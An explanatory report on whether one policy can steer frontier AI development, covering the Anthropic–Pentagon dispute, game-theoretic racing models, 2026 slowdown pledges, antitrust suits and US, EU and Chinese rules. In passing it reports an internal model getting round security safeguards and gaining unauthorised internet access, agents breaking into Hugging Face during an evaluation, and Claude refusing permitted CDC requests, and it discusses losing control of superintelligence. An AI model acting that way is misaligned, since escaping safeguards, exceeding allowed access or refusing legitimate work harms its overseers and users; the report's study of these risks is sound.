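# Whether One Policy Can Steer AI Development Among Many Competing Builders

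## What would a single AI policy be, and whom would it have to bind?

Artificial intelligence policy is the set of laws, contracts and agreements through which governments and companies decide how AI systems are built, who may use them and for what. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer makes such a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program gives useful answers. The same model can write software, sort intelligence reports or handle a customer's complaint. Almost any of these capabilities is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay Mustafa Suleyman co-wrote while running Inflection AI, warns that software that diagnoses diseases might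 also be able to create one.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run these models. Training a frontier model takes so much compute that few organisations can afford it. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026), given to a US House of Representatives committee, says that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so many people could run one if they had a copy.

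The developer decides whether others can get a copy of a model's weights. Most of the top US companies keep their weights private and sell access to their models. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with enough compute can download, run and alter it without the developer's permission or knowledge.

### Three meanings and four targets

A "single policy" can mean a policy set by one rule-maker. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Defense Department (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War), instructed his staff to write an "any lawful use" clause into all of the department's contracts for AI services. He didn't need anyone else's agreement to set this rule for every supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the instruction.

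A single AI policy can also mean one set of rules that many governments enforce. The European Union's AI Act works roughly like this. It covers 27 countries, and national authorities do most of the enforcing, although the European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models.

The loosest meaning is one shared aim behind many different rules. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, an essay for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, finds such an aim in the way four international groupings treat transparency:

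- APEC, the forum of Pacific-rim economies, relies on human officials who consider whether an AI-assisted decision is appropriate before anyone deploys the system.
- ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, wants citizens told when AI affects a decision about them.
- The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in the local culture.
- The G20 agrees on principles and leaves each member to apply them.

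Turbov argues that all four routes let people examine, contest and correct the decisions that affect them. That reading is generous, because telling someone that a machine helped decide their case does not give them a way to overturn the decision. Comparing policy documents also cannot show whether the results match in practice.

Rules can cover everyone without one body writing them all. *The AI power paradox* argues that AI governance "can have no gaps" because models spread so easily, and proposes at least three overlapping regimes: one to establish facts and advise governments, one to prevent an arms race and one to manage disruption. Accepting the argument for full coverage therefore doesn't commit anyone to a single world regulator.

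A policy under any of these meanings also needs something to act on, and there are four main candidates. One is the pace of development. US export controls on advanced chips act on pace, but only a rival's. Chan told the committee that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up China's own chip industry later. Another is which capabilities get built. The Chinese government steers this with money, and has made robotics a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

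A policy can instead govern who gets access. When Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it briefed senior officials first, then offered the model for defensive cybersecurity work and extended access to government partners. A policy can also restrict how a model is used without limiting who gets access. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

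Three of those four examples came from a government or from a company acting alone on its own product. The other had government partners but no government rule backing it. In 2023 *The AI power paradox* observed that, outside China, a handful of companies decided what models could do, who could have them and how people could use them. A single policy would have to take over some of those decisions or persuade the companies to make them the same way.

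### Who would have to agree, and what they want

As of late 2026 the leading US developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They want revenue, and Chan says that keeping their weights private has made American companies far more successful commercially than their Chinese rivals seem able to become through open release. Anthropic and OpenAI also state political aims. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes of using AI to defend democracies and defeat "our autocratic adversaries", and reports that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models". So neither company approaches a common policy as a neutral party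 between Washington and Beijing, and competition presses each of them to keep up with the other.

The best-known Chinese developers, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have less money and fewer advanced chips. Many of them publish their weights. Chan describes this as a strategy for adoption, since free models that developers can adapt will spread even if they trail the American frontier by some months. The strategy has worked, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

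Analysts disagree more about what the Chinese government wants. *The AI power paradox* held that both Washington and Beijing saw AI as a zero-sum contest for a decisive strategic edge. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, which is the purpose of the "AI Plus" programme. Chan said they are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most tasks. If Chan is right, a rule that slowed frontier development but left deployment alone would hinder Beijing less than most Americans assume.

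However, Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and that China's military has long sought AI for offensive as well as defensive purposes. Chan also traces the emphasis on adoption partly to a scarcity of chips and capital. That emphasis might weaken if chips and capital became more plentiful.

US officials want to stay ahead of China and to use the best models in the armed forces on their own terms. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's stated goal is an "AI-first fighting force".

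Most governments have no frontier developer to protect or restrain. Their access to the best models depends on their relations with a few foreign companies and states. Turbov argues that treating AI as a race between two countries hides these governments' priorities, and bases the argument on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over a decade. The researchers found bodies as different as NATO and the African Union converging on accountability for automated decisions, help for workers, data protection, security cooperation, and uses in climate and health, although they had expected fragmentation.

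Governments can easily agree on paper, so these documents are weak evidence of what they will enforce. Turbov's list of shared priorities still matters because it leaves out the pace of frontier development. A policy about pace alone would offer these governments little that they have asked for, while a policy about access and use might offer them a good deal. The African Union, for example, has called for global AI governance to reflect the views of the Global South, and would be unlikely to welcome a finished text from two governments.

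A chip-based policy would also need the cooperation of American and Chinese chipmakers, whose interests conflict. Nvidia, the American company that makes the most powerful AI chips, held 90 per cent or more of the Chinese market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent, about half of it Huawei's. Under export controls, Nvidia loses customers to Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon, which planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026. The policy might use the same controls that have shielded Chinese chipmakers from competition as they grew.

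The last group, people who run downloaded models, is not represented anywhere. It ranges from start-ups in Japan and Africa to Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. They want models that are good, cheap and easy to adapt. Nobody has a list of these users, and a rule that binds developers can affect them only before the weights are released.

### One model, two sets of aims: Anthropic and the Pentagon

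Even within one country, a government buyer and a private seller can want different things from the same model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while the two sides discussed a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

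Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day, but current models make too many mistakes to select and engage targets without a human. On surveillance, he thought the law itself was out of date, so a promise to stay within it would do little to reassure him. The US government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, at scale.

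Hegseth objected to the veto. Meeting Amodei on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold such power over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated Claude as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it.

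The same day, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted "all lawful purposes" and announced three red lines, two of them much the same as Anthropic's. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to those rules as they stand today, and that it can check compliance itself because it runs the model in the cloud behind its own safeguards. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* said the company's assurance on domestic surveillance appeared "misleading at best". On 2 March, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data.

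Anthropic's prohibition was plainer than OpenAI's, but Anthropic could not enforce it because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI kept more technical control but conceded more of the principle. A limit that one supplier sets on its own binds a customer only until the customer finds another supplier. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight firms, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, for what DW quotes as "lawful operational use" on its classified networks.

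Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found no evidence for the fear of sabotage. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and a Pentagon under secretary was still telling Amodei "I think we are very close here" in an email about a contract the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

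The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Lin's finding about remote access does not fully answer that worry, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. Still, an unwanted refusal is a defect that a buyer can test for, and it is quite different from sabotage.

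Both sides have a serious argument about power. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, defends the Pentagon's position that a military cannot plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's reply that the ruling exposes any US company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. The Pentagon could have met Thayer's concern by buying from another vendor, and Amodei had offered to make that switch easy.

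Together the two rulings kept Anthropic out of military contracts but lifted the wider bans on its business with other agencies and with contractors. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

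## Why do developers race when many say they would prefer to slow down?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement the same day. Similarly, a developer that slows its research alone could lose customers and influence to its rivals, while the technology it was worried about arrives at nearly the same time. A developer might therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Better information about rivals might be enough to change its mind, or somebody might have to make racing less profitable.

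### Two versions of the problem

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each be careful or race. In the tables below, each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B is careful (12 against 10) or races (1 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 10 if both had been careful.

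An assurance game can differ in just one number. Here, racing against a careful rival pays 2 instead of 12, perhaps because a system built in a hurry is likely to escape its maker's control:

| Assurance game | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) model a contest between states with these payoffs and call it a trust dilemma. A now prefers to be careful if B is careful and to race if B races. Mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

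Information can therefore solve the assurance game. With these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that B will be careful too. The threshold rises steeply if falling behind is a disaster. If being careful while B races gave A a payoff of −50 instead of 0, A would need to be about 86 per cent sure that B will be careful.

Information alone does not resolve the prisoner's dilemma, because A would still gain by racing even if it knew that B was being careful. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a fine of 3 for racing, which would cut the reward for racing against a careful rival from 12 to 9. An inspector would still have to find out who was racing, but only to enforce the fine.

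Researchers disagree about which game theory model fits AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the case for racing, which they say implies a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that its supporters may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the conditions under which self-interest alone would lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Those conditions depend partly on how large an advantage the winner gets. In the economic model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high enough risk of catastrophe would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. But if they can't monitor each other well, the game becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will quit first.

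Some experimental evidence suggests that people race in response to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a risk that reached at most 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind pushed people towards unsafe choices, and appetite for risk alone did not explain the results. However, each participant bore only their own risk. An AI disaster could harm a careful developer as much as a reckless one, so being careful while others race would protect a real developer less than it protected these participants.

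### How much safety a race wears away

The tables treat caution as all or nothing, but in the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses how careful to be. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

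A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of the n teams cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), and if that value exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with μ, because a larger μ makes skill decide the race, so reducing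 safety gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, so that the range of skill is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
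| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column here. Extra teams can lower it, however, when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win. More surprisingly, knowledge also raises the risk. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a leader with a narrow lead is less careful.

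This result is compatible with the assurance game, where information prevented the race, because the two models involve different information. The teams in this model learn only how capable their rivals are. They never observe a rival's precautions and cannot promise to match them, whereas in the assurance game A needs to know about B's precautions. If the model is right, it is bad that today's developers can learn a lot about each other's capabilities from public test scores but very little about each other's precautions.

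The model assumes that the race happens once, the winner takes everything and every team dislikes every other equally, but real developers release new AI models every few months and can respond to each other. The number of teams is also uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. Few of those programmes could afford to train a frontier model today, so the number of teams in the race is probably much smaller.

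### Can a state win the race?

Katzke and Futerman argue against people who want the United States to race China to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those people assume that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that racing is self-defeating if they are true.

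If ASI could disable a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the United States finished building it. Better security could stop foreign spies from stealing the research and helping rivals catch up, but it would also give those rivals a stronger reason to attack. A rival might hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

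A state that avoided war might still lose control of the system. A decisive advantage requires a very rapid jump in capability, because gradual progress would give other states time to catch up or interfere. But a rapid jump also leaves the least time to work out how to control the result. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the ASI would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which could threaten the democracy they were meant to defend.

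Katzke and Futerman conclude that this is an assurance game, in which each state would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. One of their examples shows how fragile this restraint is. In it, American leaders believe that if they build ASI, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that if they don't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. They think both outcomes are equally bad, so they build it. They would hold back only if they thought the chance of China building it was below 10 per cent.

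The argument works well against its intended target, but only if leaders believe in the dangers. A president who put the risk of losing control at 1 per cent, and did not expect a war, might well see a prisoner's dilemma. The argument also has less force for companies, which can race for customers without seeking military dominance. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to ASI from the goal of keeping a general technological lead over China, which they describe as dominant in US politics in late 2024.

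### What the developers did in 2026

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic behaved much like a player in an assurance game, who will cooperate if confident that the others will too. In February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and in June it offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. That offer would work if good information about rivals were enough to get developers to slow down. OpenAI replied that governments must decide, which left it to them to change the payoffs.

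In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing or pausing the development of more capable models. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

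Signing a statement in favor of slowing down is weak evidence of what the signer's company would do. Even in the assurance game, a developer that intends to race does better if its rival is careful (a payoff of 2 rather than 1), so it also has a reason to praise caution. Delays are better evidence because a developer gives something up by delaying.

At least two developers delayed training that autumn. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve the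 security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

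Anthropic also announced an experiment that might matter more. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve future ones. Lifland expects that keeping this up as AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, with wide uncertainty. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They used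 the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures do not independently confirm Lifland's.

In September Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of these measures adds close to that much time. Lifland thinks the world needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably needs an international agreement.

In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Amodei calling a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits. A verified Chinese pause would remove his worry about authoritarian states, but he would still want the benefits. So Anthropic may prefer slowing down together to racing, but that doesn't mean it would also prefer stopping together.

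In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Anyone who believes this will expect mutual restraint to reduce those benefits, a drawback that the tables leave out.

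Amodei himself tries to change the payoffs through the market. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which induces others to race, and that it could set the same example from second place.

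### Why the companies can't simply agree

Developers in an assurance game need to tell each other what they will do, and American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down alone or ask the government to make everyone slow down. But if it agrees with its rivals to improve their products more slowly, a court could treat the agreement much like one to limit output. Good intentions may not protect the agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had defended its ban on competitive bidding on grounds of public safety.

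On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies largely coordinated on 12 September, that the coordination began to take shape with the July statement, and that a slowdown makes a paid subscription less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

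*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and praising a rival's essay is not the same as making one. The suit could still discourage the companies from talking, because plaintiffs may be able to use statements that reassure rivals as evidence.

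The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to a "shortcut" in which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Even if the plaintiffs won, a government could still impose a slowdown.

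It is unclear how much antitrust law constrains the companies. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they can already do more safety work together than the debate over a waiver suggests. Sharing security methods is probably much easier to defend legally than a joint limit on speed, but it would do much less to end the race.

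### Who gains from a slowdown?

The Trump administration called the exemption request "moat-digging", and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because companies at the front would benefit from freezing the race while they are ahead, and compulsory tests and audits burden smaller rivals most. A joint slowdown would also spare the leaders some of the enormous cost of keeping up with each other. Amodei's announcement had a commercial context too, since Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, after the largest initial public offering on record raised $81 billion.

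Amodei replies, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a clear example. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

Some of Amodei's proposals would do little to protect Anthropic from competitors. He would let states pass stricter laws than the federal government, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had complied with AI legislation. He also wants the government to be able to block frontier training and internal use, which would affect Anthropic before almost any other company. A delay that only the leading developers observe also lets their followers catch up.

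A slowdown that bound every developer could still protect the leaders' position, but the safety argument also calls for a slowdown of that kind. The companies' motives therefore cannot show whether the policy is good. Who would set the limits matters more. If the companies negotiated the pace in private under an exemption, they could use the talks to protect their profits. That would be much harder if a public authority set the pace and independent inspectors checked compliance.

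## What have governments and companies agreed to so far?

No public authority sets the pace of AI development today, but governments and companies have produced many laws, accords and declarations about AI since 2023. How much each one constrains a developer depends on whom it binds, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what happens if they don't comply. Most of the American and international agreements of 2026 list reasonable measures but set no penalty for failing to take them.

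### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six leaders as Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI now belongs to SpaceX.

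Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four steps the companies agreed to take. Each company will put "robust internal controls" on its models so that it knows what they can do and how well they are aligned. It will give its internal monitoring staff enough authority to keep the models from hacking into other systems. An "independent external auditor" will assess whether the controls work, and a committee of the company's board will evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. None of these steps limits how fast a company may train models or who may use them. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised to.

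Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote Trump's theory that the companies will police each other because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. That risk gives a company a reason to avoid accidents its customers would hear about, but much less reason to slow down for a danger that falls mainly on other people.

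The audits also have weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This lets the designers set the standard, and a company that sets a low one could pass easily. The findings go to the company's own directors, and the four steps do not require anyone to share them with a regulator.

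Still, a director who has read a bad report cannot plead ignorance later. American shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers. A moral promise might gain some legal force this way. However, Duball points out that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with bad actors included the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

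Ordinary law also applies to AI companies, whether or not they sign an agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Duball describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud statute, and argues that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the plaintiffs win, OpenAI will face a more concrete penalty than any in the accord.

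Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but he did not name them or describe their powers. Amodei, standing with the other executives, said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

### Federal orders and state laws

Congress has not made the four steps compulsory. On the day of the signing, senators reportedly blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of the House's AI task force.

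The federal government relies on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it mostly as a cybersecurity measure. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), officials decide through a classified process which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit, so officials who found something alarming during that period could ask the developer to delay the release but could not use the order to require a delay.

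It is unclear whether anyone will test the models during those 30 days. Tanner and colleagues observe that the order does not directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives the standards institute, which houses the government's AI evaluators, only a consultative role. Those evaluators have separate agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Nobody has explained whether those agreements will be linked to the process set out in the order.

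Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that does have a penalty. It tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. This made the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic general policy.

Several states have gone further than the federal government. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists three laws that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He calls them transparency legislation because they aim to make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

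California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. California's main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

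The law relies on company disclosures and on employees, whom it protects if they report dangers, rather than on state inspections. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The four largest American investors in AI together planned to spend that much about every 50 seconds in 2026. Publicity may matter more than the fine, since journalists, investors and rivals can hold a company to its published framework.

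Amodei argued in June that transparency was no longer enough. He proposed that every model above a threshold of compute should undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The testers would look for four dangers:

- help with cyberattacks;
- help with biological weapons;
- loss of human control over the system;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

If the tests showed that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei compares this power to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which does not let airlines fly a new type of aircraft until it has passed its tests. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. To prevent political favouritism, he would limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against arbitrary decisions.

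This is much stronger than anything in the accord that Amodei signed three months later. But a power over release would not stop a developer from using an unreleased model inside the company, for instance to automate its own research. Amodei's November proposals would close that gap because they also cover training and internal use.

### Binding rules in Europe and China

The European Union and China have laws that cover their whole markets, and regulators to enforce them. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to begin in August 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed these duties by 16 months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that already have their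 own safety rules, 2 August 2028.

The EU AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to makers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These makers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a dangerous model off the European market.

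The European Commission has a power over American frontier models that Trump's order disclaims, but it covers only sales in Europe. An American developer can still train any model at home, use it there, and release it in Europe later or never.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023) cover companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. These companies must use lawful training data, protect personal information and label some kinds of generated content. They must also exclude material that threatens state power or conflicts with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

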